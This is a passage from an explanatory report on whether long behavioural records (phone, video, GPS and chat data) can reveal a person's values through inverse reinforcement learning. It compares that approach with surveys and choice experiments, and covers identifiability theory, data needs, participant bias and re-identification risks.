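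Before predicting, the model writes out reasoning that often mentions the user's habits and preferences. Removing this reasoning made the predictions worse. But Shaikh and colleagues have not tested whether it describes the user accurately, and training rewarded it only for leading to correct predictions.

The difference between predicting and helping matters in practice once a system acts on its predictions. Shaikh and colleagues released a demonstration assistant that passes predicted actions to an agent that can operate a computer. This could save time for someone who reliably pays bills on the first of the month, but if someone reliably watches videos instead of writing a report, the assistant would open the videos. The researchers note that people who habitually procrastinate may not want a model that helps them do it. They suggest guiding the system with methods that elicit people's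 values, which would require evidence beyond the screen recording.

An IRL model fitted to data from the same phones would assign reward weights to, for example, videos and finished reports, but the difficulty would remain. If the model assumed the procrastinator was Boltzmann-rational, it would infer a high reward for videos and recommend more of them.

### What the researchers compared their results with

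| Study | People | Length per person | What the model could represent | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen taxis (Pan and colleagues) | Three groups of 200 drivers | Six months | Ten features of places and times | Estimated earnings |
| Smart homes (Lin and Cook) | 8 | 149 to 1,788 days | Time and activity in parts of the home | Medical diagnosis |
| Singapore schedules (Liang and colleagues) | 21,936 | One day | Five kinds of activity | Other people's reported days |
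| Google Maps (Barnes and colleagues) | Drivers on 110 million trips | Separate trips | Roads and routes | Routes people took |
| Phones (Shaikh and colleagues) | 20 | 28 days | Descriptions of actions on the screen, without rewards | The person's next actions |

The models could only find values that their features could express, and these features are narrow. The taxi model cannot represent a driver's reasons for avoiding a district after a robbery, or for staying near a school in the afternoon to collect a child. It would have to account for both through pickups, traffic and distances. The smart-home sensors detect that someone is sitting in the living room, but not whether that person is watching television or talking to a daughter on the phone, which would matter more to most people than where they sit. The descriptions of phone screens contain much more detail, but they omit everything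 that happens away from the phone.

Each comparison also tests something other than values. Earnings are a sensible measure of success if a driver works mainly for money, but a driver who accepts a lower income to be home for dinner would count as a failure. Comparing the weights with a diagnosis can show that they contain information about health. Matching a person's next action or route shows only that the model predicts behaviour.

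None of the researchers in the five studies asked the people in the recordings whether the inferred weights described what they wanted. Asking would have been impractical with Google Maps, and the phone study had no inferred weights. It would have been easier in the smart homes, where interviewing eight people would have added little work to years of recording. Half of these people had problems with memory or thinking, so some of their answers would have needed careful interpretation. But Lin and Cook could at least have asked the resident whose routine changed in four rooms whether they had noticed the change and welcomed it.

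## Do long records reveal values better than asking people?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would infer the same people's values twice, once from a long behavioural record and once from a snapshot such as a survey, and then check both results against a third source of evidence. The indirect evidence favours several well-chosen questions over a single survey, but it does not show that passive recording is generally better than asking.

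### Why a survey cannot be the judge

Researchers usually test inferences from digital records against surveys. *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (2020) used Facebook data from 125 undergraduates and treated their scores on the widely used Schwartz Value Survey as the correct answers. Kyriaki Kalimeri and colleagues did something similar in 2019 with the web browsing and smartphone use of 7,633 Americans. Their models predicted demographic facts well, but moral traits and values less well.

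A weak correlation between survey scores and scores inferred from behaviour could mean that behaviour contains little information about values, or that the survey measures them badly. Suppose survey scores have a correlation of 0.7 with people's true values, and scores inferred from a behavioural record have a correlation of 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Researchers who took the survey as the truth would conclude that the record was not very accurate, although it was the better measure.

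A third measure would show whether the survey or the record is more accurate, even if it were less accurate than both. If its correlation with the true values were 0.6, it would correlate 0.42 with the survey and 0.48 with the record. But its errors must be unrelated to theirs. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) explains that when people and algorithms judge someone's personality from the same digital data, they agree partly because they share a source, whereas a questionnaire draws on a different kind of knowledge. Questionnaires based on different theories of personality can also disagree, with correlations below 0.4 between traits of the same name.

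*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a way to obtain independent measures. Participants donate their existing digital histories, and researchers link them to interviews, clinical assessments or other outcomes. For values, it is hard to identify a neutral outcome. A fair test would probably need both careful interviews and later behaviour. An interview is another self-report, so it might share a survey's errors, such as those caused by a wish to look good, while later behaviour might share the record's errors, such as those caused by habits the person regrets.

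In *Measuring adolescents' well-being*, Sivak and Smirnov (2020) compared surveys of 144 Russian high-school students with their activity on a social network and with daily measures of mood and sleep over four months. They concluded that digital traces can supplement surveys but not replace them.

### A month of chats against a survey

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Twenty people texted a chatbot called Day, whose instructions did not mention values, for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. The participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature.

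A language model then answered five questions on each person's behalf, once using the chats and once using the 19 survey scores. For comparison, it also answered with random values and as the person's opposite. Participants rated each answer from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", without knowing which was which. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0% to 100%.

| Basis for the answers | Question about wealth | Question about community | Three personal questions | Overall |
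|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Survey | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| The person's opposite | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The chats did slightly better than the survey, but with 20 people the gap could easily be due to chance. Style may also explain part of the gap, because a model that had read someone's messages could copy their tone or mention that they were scared of heights. One participant said such details made the answer feel personal. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could sound like someone while misrepresenting their values.

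In another blind comparison, participants saw two charts of their values, one based on the survey and one on what the model inferred from their chats, so tone could not affect their choice. 75% thought the survey chart represented them better, which is unsurprising because it showed their own answers.

Both the survey and the model produced errors. One participant had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. The model gave low scores to values that people hadn't mentioned. One man had never mentioned national security to Day, so the model rated its importance to him as 2 out of 6, but he had rated it 5. Longer records reduce this problem only if the missing subject eventually comes up.

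Ordinary conversations can contain information that a standard survey omits. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) analysed 79 chat histories that 18 people had exported from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. A language model rated the values each person expressed in each conversation, and the researchers combined the ratings into a profile for each relationship. A classifier using these profiles matched new conversations to the right relationship with twice the odds of random guessing. For someone with four relationships, it would be right 40% of the time instead of 25%.

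Before they saw any results, the participants reported how they thought their values differed between relationships. Their reports matched the inferred differences better than chance, so a survey with separate questions about family, friends and colleagues might capture much of the same information, though a survey that produces a single profile cannot.

### How reliable is one answer?

Another weakness of surveys is that people do not always give the same answer twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of children, years of life they would gain and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to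 two weeks.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. If departures were independent, someone who departed 20% of the time would give two different answers to the same comparison about 32% of the time when asked twice.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted models to each person's choices. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, the models' error rate was 11 to 16 percentage points higher than for the other groups. Models trained on these people's choices in a single session tended to become less accurate as the sessions went on.

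This is a good argument against relying on a single survey, but it supports repeated surveys as much as passive recording. If someone's underlying preference stays the same and they give their usual answer 80% of the time, departing from it at random, the most common of five answers will be the usual one 94% of the time.

Repeated sessions did not show why people changed. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. An AI system should follow a considered change of view and ignore the effects of tiredness, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons too. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and the study lasted only a few days, so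 it cannot show how views change over years.

### Choosing or describing

People often find it easier to make a choice than to describe their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 more choices, which the researchers used to test the system's predictions.

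| Information given to the AI system | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description the AI system wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Just two informative choices could match the accuracy of the written instructions. Two easy choices, such as between a good lottery and an obviously worse one, raised accuracy only to 68%. The success of the AI-written descriptions suggests that words can express these preferences, but that people have trouble finding the right words. Participants also had trouble judging which method suited them. They picked the method that was more accurate for them only 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

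Learning from choices worked better than learning from descriptions here, but the choices covered only a short period, as the whole experiment took 27 minutes on average. The test also used more lotteries, so it measured how well the system predicted similar choices. Lotteries involve much less temptation than Anna's afternoon coffee. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which people give too much weight to the present, and point out that it may then be unclear which preferences are their true ones.

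### When behaviour misleads

Social media is one of these cases. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, describes an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some were paid to cut down for a few weeks and still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Others could limit their own future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use. According to the economists' model, self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

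A standard IRL system would treat all this use as evidence that people like social media. The experiment revealed the problem by letting people decide in advance how much they wanted to use their phones. A passive record could contain similar evidence if someone happened to set a limit, but most records would contain few such decisions.

Behaviour can also mislead if a value always coincides with a superficial feature. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) imagine a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, these doctors all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that noticed only the specialty would steer the patient away from doctors in other specialties who explain treatments well.

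To see whether language models make this mistake, the researchers showed nine of them a fictional user's past choices. For example, the user always chose an option that combined avoiding harm with formal language over one that combined justice with informal language. The models had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm with informal language or justice with formal language. Across many such combinations, the models predicted the option with the user's preferred value only 30% of the time. Explicit instructions to follow the value raised the rate to 33%.

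Increasing the number of examples from five to 40 made no difference, as one would expect when every example fits both explanations. The models' choices between the two could depend only on their prior assumptions. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have better assumptions, but the examples alone would still not show which explanation is right. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect correlation as a worst case. In a real record covering several years, the patient might meet a talkative surgeon or a hurried family doctor, and the patient's reaction would help to separate the two explanations.

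An experimenter can create such a situation instead of waiting for it. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to an online cooking game with 60-second rounds, in which participants earned points for delivering onion soup. Another player, actually a bot, had to walk further to fetch onions, and participants could help by passing some across, which took time. Among 300 American adults, those who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, compared with 0.14 for those who identified as White. The reward functions inferred for each group reflected this difference. In a new task about donating money, the agent using the Latino group's reward function donated more often than the agent using the White group's.

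A short game can therefore reveal something about altruism, because players have to give something up to help. Anna could spend two years in her office without facing such a clear choice. But the game revealed group averages, which are weak evidence about individuals because the gap between the groups was less than half the typical spread within them. The researchers also had to specify by hand that having onions in the game corresponded to having money in the donation task.

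Altruism in the game was also easy to influence. Participants who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first. An observer would have drawn different conclusions about the same person from rounds only minutes apart. A longer record could show how much that person usually shared.

### Which data leave the least ambiguity?

These experiments compare small amounts of particular data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare types of data in theory, assuming that the observer has an unlimited amount and knows how rewards produce it. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂,

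f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, f can distinguish any two reward functions that g can distinguish. This gives the following ranking, from least to most ambiguous:

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of a trajectory | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from their starting points | Some potential shaping, and rewards for events that are never reached |
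| A Boltzmann-rational policy | All potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| An optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Potential shaping is the change to Anna's rewards that left her behaviour the same. Short comparisons can distinguish the three reward functions in that example, for instance if an observer repeatedly asks her to choose between two single days and her answers follow the same formula as labellers' comparisons.

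| Her rewards | Afternoons with coffee | Prefers a rested day to a tired one, both without coffee | Prefers a rested day with coffee to one without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee 1, tired day −3 | 48% | 95% | 73% |
| Coffee −0.08, tired day 0 | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| Coffee 1.72, tired day −5 | 48% | 99% | 85% |

The question about tired and rested days helps because Anna never faces that choice in daily life. She can choose whether to have coffee, but not whether to wake up rested. Asking her to compare whole trajectories can be less useful. If they all began on the same rested day, the adjustments would cancel out, and all three reward functions would predict the same answers.

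The question about coffee works only if Anna judges the day on its own. If she also thinks about how she will sleep, she will choose the day with coffee 48% of the time under all three reward functions, just as she does in the office. The theory assumes that people can judge part of a trajectory without considering what follows, which may be hard in practice.

It also relies on the way people make mistakes. If Anna always preferred the rested day, the observer would learn that a tired day was worse but not by how much. If she preferred it 95% of the time, the formula would imply a difference of three points. Noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than perfectly consistent ones under this formula, but Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not have this property. In the kidney study, people's inconsistency depended partly on how difficult the comparison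 was, as the formula predicts, but also on how many features they used and how long they took to answer.

If we accept these assumptions, about 115 independent answers to the question about tired and rested days would measure the penalty for a tired day as precisely as two years of coffee choices, one year with ordinary coffee and one with decaf. But Anna would soon remember her previous answers, so her new ones would not be independent. The researchers in the kidney study tried to prevent this by changing the order of the patients and their features. An observer could also vary the details of the days in Anna's questions.

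If Anna is Boltzmann-rational and her circumstances never change, an unlimited record of her behaviour is still enough to find the best policy for her. Asking her to compare outcomes may not be enough, even if her answers are perfectly consistent, because a ranking does not show whether a good outcome is worth the risk of a bad one.

### Asking questions after watching

A record can also help an observer decide what to ask. Anna's thousand afternoons with coffee at €2 fit two explanations. Either a coffee is worth three points to her and each euro one, or a coffee is worth five points and each euro two. An assistant could ask Anna whether she would buy a coffee today for €4. She would say yes with probability 0.27 under the first explanation and 0.05 under the second. A yes would give odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the first. A no would be much less informative, giving odds of 1.3 to 1 in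 favour of the second.

The roboticist Erdem Bıyık and colleagues have developed a method that starts with demonstrations, which provide a lot of information early on, to narrow down the possible reward functions. The person then compares trajectories chosen to distinguish between the remaining reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. However, they find that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same, and they expect more benefit from data about several environments. Questions have an important advantage here, because an assistant can ask Anna about decaf before her office stocks it. Her answer would be hypothetical, though, and she might behave differently when the decaf arrived.

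Comparisons still do not show why Anna prefers one option. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) combines learning from human feedback with reflective dialogue, in which people think about what they want from the system. A behavioural record could make such a conversation more concrete. For example, an assistant might point out that Anna has coffee on most afternoons when she is tired and ask whether she wants to keep doing so. In the study of chat histories, participants used their profiles to connect changes in their values to life events and to reconsider how they saw themselves.

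But reading the system's account can also influence a person's answer. The man who had given national security 5 out of 6 began to doubt himself when he read why the model had given it 2. He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have persuaded him of something false. Yun and colleagues consider this an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. If Anna agrees with her assistant's account of her values, that is weak evidence that the account is right. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem by recording participants' own views before showing them any results. Anna's assistant could likewise ask what she thinks of her coffee habit before showing her the record.

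## What would have to be recorded, for how long and from whom?

Phones and cameras record positions, taps and pixels, which researchers have to convert into the situations and actions that IRL takes as input. Anything they leave out can distort the inferred reward function, however long the recording runs.

### Four things to know about each decision

For every decision, an observer needs to know the situation, the options open to the person, the action, and what the person believed would follow from it. In one of the simple examples in *Data for IRL*, an agent walks to a corner to fetch a key, then to another corner to open a chest containing the reward. If the data do not include whether the agent has the key, the first walk seems pointless. Maximum-entropy IRL inferred a reward somewhere along the way and did not capture the connection between the key and the chest. The causal version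 did much better in this maze but does not solve the general problem of missing features. If someone handed the agent the key, it would go straight to the chest, but the inferred reward function could still send it along the old route. A GPS record could lead to the same mistake if Anna went home to fetch her swimming pass before going to the pool.

The belief is missing in another example, in which a person takes a long route because they do not know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes that they know about it will infer that something along the long route is rewarding. Suppose the shortcut would save Anna ten minutes, each worth 0.2 points to her, and she walks the long way 20 times in a row. For those 20 walks to have even a 50% chance of happening, the observer has to suppose that the scenery is worth about 5.3 points to her. An assistant that used this estimate would recommend the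 long route even when she was late.

The record would have to include the options a person had, which are easy to overlook. A receipt shows what Anna bought, but not what the shop had run out of. Tran and colleagues describe a traveller who avoids a toll road, and list six possible reasons. A flexible reward function could account for any of them, so telling them apart requires other data.

| Possible reason for the detour | What could reveal it |
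|---|---|
| The traveller dislikes paying the toll | Choices on days with different tolls |
| A child has to be at school by a fixed time | The household's commitments |
| The traveller has no suitable vehicle | The vehicles available that day |
| The traveller lacked information about the roads | What the traveller knew on setting out |
| The GPS lost the signal for part of the trip | A log of signal quality |
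| Other drivers had congested the toll road | Traffic on both routes |

No sensor records what the traveller knew, so the practical way to find out is to ask soon afterwards. Many phone studies already send participants short questions during the day, and these would have to include some such as "Did you know the toll road was open?"

Online records systematically miss much of what happens offline. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days to prepare for an exam. A technology company may have a log of all the reading, but probably not of the student taking the exam, passing it and getting an internship as a result. Emails might reveal some of these events, but the reading would still dominate the data. An IRL system could easily infer that the student reads for pleasure. Recording the student for more terms would strengthen this inference, because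 the exams would be missing every time.

### Turning recordings into actions

Computer use is comparatively easy to convert into states and actions, since software can log both what was on the screen and what the user clicked. Video is harder because an important action may be subtle, such as a nod or a slight nudge of the controls in Steinhardt and Evans's example of two pilots.

Deciding what counts as an action also involves a judgement about values. If software labels a pilot's reflexive blow against an attacker as an action, IRL will search for a reward that explains it. If the software ignores reflexes, the blow is left out of the data. IRL cannot correct either decision, because its data doesn't include the mental processes behind the blow. Many everyday movements, such as Anna unlocking her phone without thinking, are somewhere between a reflex and a choice.

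For their study of phone use, Shaikh and colleagues built a tool called NAPsack that converts screen recordings into written actions:

1. It groups neighbouring clicks, scrolls or keystrokes into bursts.
2. It keeps the screenshots from just before and after each burst and discards the rest.
3. It divides the remaining screenshots into chunks of 60.
4. A model that can interpret images describes the actions in each chunk, such as opening a particular folder.

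To test NAPsack, one of the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions of computer use, and two of them wrote 354 descriptions of the actions by hand. A language model rated NAPsack's descriptions against theirs on the same scale used for the predictions. The two researchers also compared the versions in pairs without using the scores.

| Version | Similarity to human descriptions | Comparisons won | Storage |
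|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session at once | 0.48 | 19% | 295 MB |
| Divided into chunks | 0.57 | 45% | 295 MB |
| Chunks, with only the screenshots around activity | 0.60 | 50% | 76 MB |
| The same, with clicks and keystrokes | 0.70 | 86% | 76 MB |

Clicks and keystrokes helped because they reveal brief actions, such as typing a single command, that screenshots can miss. The month of phone recordings that Shaikh and colleagues used had neither, so the third version is the better guide to the quality of those labels, though it was tested on a computer, not a phone.

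Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide behaviour. In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded one volunteer's life through camera glasses and described it at five levels of detail. The finest level has 529,431 events of about five seconds each, and the coarsest has 1,236 events of about 39 minutes. Anna's break would appear at the finest level as reaching for a cup and pressing a button, but at the coarsest it may be recorded only as part of an afternoon of work.

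To get from one level to the next, a language model merges events that seem to share a goal. Unpacking, sorting and storing food become "Organize purchased groceries". This makes the data easier to use, but the labels then already contain a guess about what the person was trying to do. If the model describes Anna's break as "getting coffee" when she went to see a colleague, IRL will start from the wrong goal. Human checkers found no error in 88% of the finest descriptions, and most of the errors were minor, such as confusing the left and right hands, but a description that is accurate about Anna's movements can still be wrong about her reasons for them.

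### How long is long enough?

A record has to be longer than the plans it is supposed to reveal. *Data for IRL* includes a maze in which the observer sees only part of the agent's path, and six different locations could be its destination. When Ben's record included one evening after each exam, it took about 17 exams to become confident that he disliked studying. That is a year and a half of data if he has an exam every month, but 17 years if he has one a year, and his feelings about studying may well change in that time. People pursue some goals, such as qualifying as a doctor, only once, so a person's record can't contain repeated examples of them.

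The record must also cover enough different situations. A calculation in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an upper limit on the probability of missing at least one:

P(some situation is missing) ≤ S × (1 − p)^N

Here S is the number of situations that the person's behaviour can lead to, N is the number of independent trajectories, and p is the chance that a trajectory includes the rarest situation. Suppose Anna's life contains 50 kinds of situation and each day is a trajectory. If the rarest situation occurs on one day in 100, 688 days are enough for a 95% chance of seeing every situation at least once. If it occurs once a year, the record would have to cover 2,518 days, or almost seven years. Even that could be too short, because illness and unemployment come in long spells and so real days are not independent. Seeing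 a situation once is also weak evidence of what she usually does in it.

Most additional days resemble earlier ones. Luong and Aledavood (2026), in *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, combined three studies that tracked sleep, movement and device use, covering 1,086 people and 153,000 days in total. They sorted the days into eight types and found that a person's two most common types made up about 58% of their days. At that rate, a year contains about 210 days of the two main types and an average of 26 days of each of the other six. This suggests that a longer record adds new kinds of days much more slowly than it adds data, although days with similar sensor readings could still involve different choices.

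### What the theorems ask for

Researchers have also calculated how the amount of data needed grows with the difficulty of the problem. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who wants to find all the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. In the hardest cases, the number of observations must be at least proportional to

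(H³ × S × A / ε²) × ( log(1/δ) + S )

where H is the number of steps in the decision problem, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much. With many situations, doubling their number takes almost four times as much. The result assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the observer can ask what the person would do in any situation. Someone who only records Anna has to wait for situations to arise.

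*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) requires neither such questions nor optimal behaviour. It proves that the squared error in the reward weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, so four times as many trajectories halve the error. This error excludes combinations of weights that do not affect behaviour, so it does not measure the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data. If the behavioural model is wrong, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones.

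Their proof also assumes known transition probabilities and independent trajectories from a single policy, and it is unclear what should count as a trajectory in a human life. If each year counts as one, ten years of data give only ten trajectories, and Anna is unlikely to have kept the same policy throughout. Counting days gives 3,650, but splits any plan that lasts longer than a day. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the data as a continuous chain of situations and actions, which is closer to a record of one person. It still assumes a fixed policy, and it uses a mathematical convention to choose one of the many reward functions that fit the data.

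The task is also harder when the person gives more weight to future rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an upper limit on the reward error that multiplies any error in the estimated choice probabilities by 1/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. This multiplier is 10 when β is 0.9 and 100 when β is 0.99. The limit also grows when the data cover the relevant situations poorly. None of these results gives a recommended number of months of recording for a person whose policy changes.

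### Learning from other people

Data from other people can partly make up for a short record. Almost everyone objects to hurting people needlessly, as *Data for IRL* points out, so an IRL system does not have to relearn this for each person. Partial pooling, a common statistical method, combines the estimate from a person's own data with the average for similar people, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

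Suppose people like Anna lose 2 points on average from a tired day, with a standard deviation of 1, and Anna loses 3. With the slightly milder coffee as the comparison, the estimate from Anna's data alone had a standard error of 3.3 points, so pooling would give her data a weight of only 8%, and the combined estimate would average 2.08. With the decaf, the standard error was 0.4, so her data would get a weight of 86%, and the combined estimate would average 2.86.

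Pooling therefore makes the estimates more stable, but it pulls unusual people towards the group when their own records are uninformative. It also cannot fill a gap that everyone's records share. If nobody's record includes exams, students will seem to read for pleasure, however many of them are pooled. The group should include people with different values and different circumstances, including some whose offices have decaf. *Data for IRL* warns that a system that had learned only the values of a Silicon Valley programmer would serve an Indian farmer badly.

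### Sixty afternoons of random prices

Deliberately varying the options a person faces can be more informative than recording for extra months. Suppose a coffee is again worth three points to Anna and each euro one, and the café charges her either €1 or €3 at random every afternoon. She buys on 88% of the €1 afternoons and 50% of the €3 afternoons. After 60 afternoons, the standard error of the estimated weight on a euro is about 0.34 points.

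Suppose the observer simply records her for two years, and the price rises from €2 to €2.10 halfway through. The standard error is about 1.65 points, which is too large to show whether she cares about money at all. With such a small price change, matching the precision of the 60 afternoons would take about 48 years of recording.

Randomisation also keeps price changes from being tied to other changes in Anna's life. If the café raised its price in December, when Anna was more tired than usual, she might buy as much coffee as before, and an observer could conclude that the price did not matter to her. A price set at random would not depend on the season. Random restrictions, such as switching off the coffee machine in randomly chosen weeks, would also help to distinguish habit from lasting preference.

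These experiments have limits. Anna might skip a €3 coffee hoping to pay €1 tomorrow, and yesterday's purchase could affect today's through habit, so changing prices weekly might work better than changing them daily. Researchers also can't randomly assign her a child or a serious illness. But even small experiments provide a test that passive data can't. Tran and colleagues argue that predicting held-out trips only tests prediction under existing conditions, and that checking whether a method has recovered people's preferences requires interventions or data with known preferences. They found little such evidence in transport research.

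### What researchers have recorded so far

Existing recordings tend to cover a few people in detail or many people in little detail. Three projects used first-person video. *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed housemates for a week, *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected clips over several weeks or months, and Meng and colleagues followed their one volunteer for four months. The Human Screenome Project takes a screenshot every five seconds while a participant's phone is in use. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 111 million of these screenshots. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* used phone logs from all 50 states.

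| Recording | People | Time span | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | 7 days | 40% of waking hours |
| First-person video (Chen and colleagues) | 20 | 20 to 120 days | 1.4% of waking hours |
| First-person video (Meng and colleagues) | 1 | 126 days | 39% of waking hours |
| Phone screenshots (Kelly and colleagues) | 145 | Up to a year | About 1,040 hours of phone use for the median person |
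| Sleep, movement and device use (Luong and Aledavood) | 1,086 | Weeks to a year | About 141 days per person on average |
| Phone logs (*Smartphone use in a large US adult population*) | 10,099 | 4 weeks | Hourly phone use |

None of these combines many people, several years and most of the waking day. The averages also hide large differences. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the number of screenshots per person ranges from 4,204 to 2,471,180, or from about six hours of phone use to more than 3,400 hours. Meng and colleagues' volunteer recorded nothing on 18 of the 126 days, and paused on other days to charge the glasses or for activities incompatible with wearing them. Luong and Aledavood left out location because too much GPS data was missing, and communication because the studies had logged calls and text messages but not messaging apps.

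Some of the video is unsuitable for learning values because of how the researchers collected or edited it. Yang and colleagues asked their six volunteers to organise a party, and encouraged them to do something more meaningful when they spent a long time lying down and watching TikTok. Every three hours, staff took the glasses away for about an hour, and the volunteers had to stay in their rooms. An IRL system would attribute some of the researchers' wishes to the volunteers.

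Chen and colleagues started with more than 400 hours from 30 people and kept 301 hours from 20. Among other things, they removed long stationary recordings and "overly monotonous activities". This makes sense for testing the memory of AI models, which was their purpose, but it could reverse an inferred preference. If Anna rests for 60% of her free time and an editor deletes two thirds of the resting, she will seem to rest for only 33% of the time that remains, and activity will look more rewarding to her than rest.

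Recordings also need to include evidence of what events meant to the person. Kelly and colleagues' participants answered questionnaires every fortnight, but these covered depression and anxiety rather than the reasons for their choices. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) pairs personal photo archives spanning several years with their owners' notes, which could help explain the events they show. However, people photograph holidays much more often than ordinary days.

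### Who takes part and who stays

Volunteers may differ from other people in the values that researchers want to learn. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) recruited teenagers through one sec, an app that helps people open distracting apps less often, so many of them probably already wanted to use their phones less. Of the 400 who enrolled, 312 managed to install everything, and 243 provided enough usable data. Results from this group could exaggerate how much teenagers in general want to cut down.

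Technical requirements exclude people as well. The one sec app worked only on iPhones at the time, and *Person-Specific Analyses of Smartphone Use and Mental Health* accepted only people who were the sole user of an Android phone. *EmoPhone* (2026) recruited 328 people for four or five weeks each and dropped 31 whose devices recorded too little or who answered too few questions. The remaining participants were mostly men, and their average age was about 23 or 24.

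The direction of the bias is hard to guess. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 young people who had let researchers log their phone use with the 4,259 participants in the larger study they came from. Families with an annual income of $100,000 or less made up 51% of the first group and 41% of the second, so the logged group was less well-off. After three weeks, 283 of the 397 who answered a follow-up survey (71%) were willing to continue for longer, but they were only 57% of all 495.

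Small differences in dropout add up over a long study. Suppose half the participants value privacy highly and 15% of them leave each month, compared with 5% of the others. After a year, those who value privacy highly will be only 21% of the remaining participants. A prior based on the people who stayed would understate how much a new user cares about privacy, and an assistant that relied on it might record more than that user wanted.

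Even participants who never drop out can leave gaps in their records that depend on their values. If Anna takes off her camera glasses whenever she visits her sick mother, her record will contain many coffees and hardly any of the visits. A log of when she paused the recording, with a broad reason such as "family", would at least let an observer treat those hours as missing instead of assuming nothing important happened.

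## What does a long record expose, and can it be protected?

Anna has good reason to take off her camera glasses at her mother's house. Anyone who obtained her record would have three things that she might want to keep private:

- the recording itself, which shows where she was, what she wrote and who was with her;
- sensitive facts that someone could infer from it, such as an illness she has never mentioned;
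- her reward function, from which someone could work out what would change her behaviour.

A measure that protects the recording may do nothing for the inferences or the reward function.

### Finding the person in the data

The traditional protection is to remove names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) was an early demonstration that this protection is weak. It used fifteen months of phone location data from 1.5 million people. When the data gave each person's nearest antenna every hour, four points were enough to single out 95% of them. A colleague who remembered four times and places Anna had been could probably find her record and see where else she had gone.

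Web browsing is similarly distinctive. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* that 95% of 2,148 German users had a unique combination of four most-visited sites. For most users, the two sites they visited least were enough to distinguish them.

Changing a person's pseudonym periodically helps only partly, because behaviour is stable. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise 43,606 phone users by their patterns of calls and texts. Given a week of data on a person and their contacts, it found the same person in earlier data 52% of the time, and 24% of the time when the gap was 20 weeks. For location profiles, *Expanding the attack surface* estimates that accuracy falls by only about 0.93 percentage points for each extra week.

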